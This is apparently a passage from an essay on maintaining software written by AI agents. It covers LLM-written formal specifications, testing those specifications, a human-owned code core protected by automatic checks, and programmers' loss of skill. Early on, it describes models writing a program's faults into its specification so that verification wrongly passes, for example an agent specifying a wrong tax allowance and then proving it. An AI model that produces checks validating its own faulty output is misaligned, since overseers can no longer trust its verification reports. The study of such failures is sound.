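A model that sees faulty code may write the fault into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that only about a quarter of incorrect programs received a usable specification that matched the written requirement. When the verifier wrongly accepted a faulty program, it was usually because the model had followed the program instead of the requirement, which was the reason in 82 percent of such cases for GPT-5.5. An agent that read the faulty tax program could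 specify an allowance of 10,000 for married couples and then prove that the program grants it.

People can also test a specification by giving it an input with a wrong output and checking whether it rejects the pair. The incomplete sorting specification would accept 1, 1, 1 as the output for 3, 1, 2, which reveals the missing line. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary test suites reliably exposed wrong or incomplete specifications in its experiments, apart from a few edge cases. The programs were small, and somebody still had to know the correct outputs.

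Careful reading also misses mistakes. Ye and colleagues reviewed all their specifications by hand, but they also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. The proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. Such proofs would not expose a specification that is merely too weak, because a correct program still satisfies it.

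### Keeping people able to make repairs

A company can also try to avoid losing its understanding of the program. It could reserve a core that people write and read themselves, such as the rules that determine payments, and leave screens and reports to agents. At 300 lines an hour, a programmer could reread a core of 20,000 lines in about 67 hours, compared with 2,600 hours for all of Bun. Automatic checks like those of the OpenAI team could stop agents from changing the core or bypassing it. This would preserve understanding, the ability to make changes and independence from any agent only in the core, where the company would give up some of the agents' speed.

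Some programmers already divide the work this way. In interviews for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), four delegated coding tasks but kept control of business logic or major decisions. The interviews don't show that this division works.

Recording the reasons for decisions takes less work. A useful record lists the alternatives people rejected and what would make them reconsider, since the code shows only what they chose. Records preserve some of the understanding that would otherwise be lost when a programmer leaves. But Naur's compiler team had extensive notes and still misunderstood the design, so records alone are probably not enough.

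Programmers also need practice. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. Of those surveyed, 82 percent reported spending less time writing code, and work had shifted towards checking. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 64.2 percent of practitioners named loss of skill as a problem. According to the paper, these opinions don't establish any measurable change in ability.

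People may be poor judges of this. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on programmers' own impressions.

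*When the Scaffold Stays On* follows 10,419 people on a competitive programming website and argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one of them is learning. Testing them without AI helps to tell them apart. The study infers who used AI from patterns such as fewer failed attempts, so it may misclassify some people. Practising for contests also differs from maintaining a large program.

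A company could apply the idea by putting an old bug back into a copy of its software and asking a programmer to find and fix it without AI. Doing this one day a month would take about 5 percent of each programmer's working time. These studies don't show how much skill such drills would preserve, or whether a team that practised on old bugs would cope better with a new one. But if a kind of repair that took two days last year now takes nine, the company would find out while it still had an agent to help.
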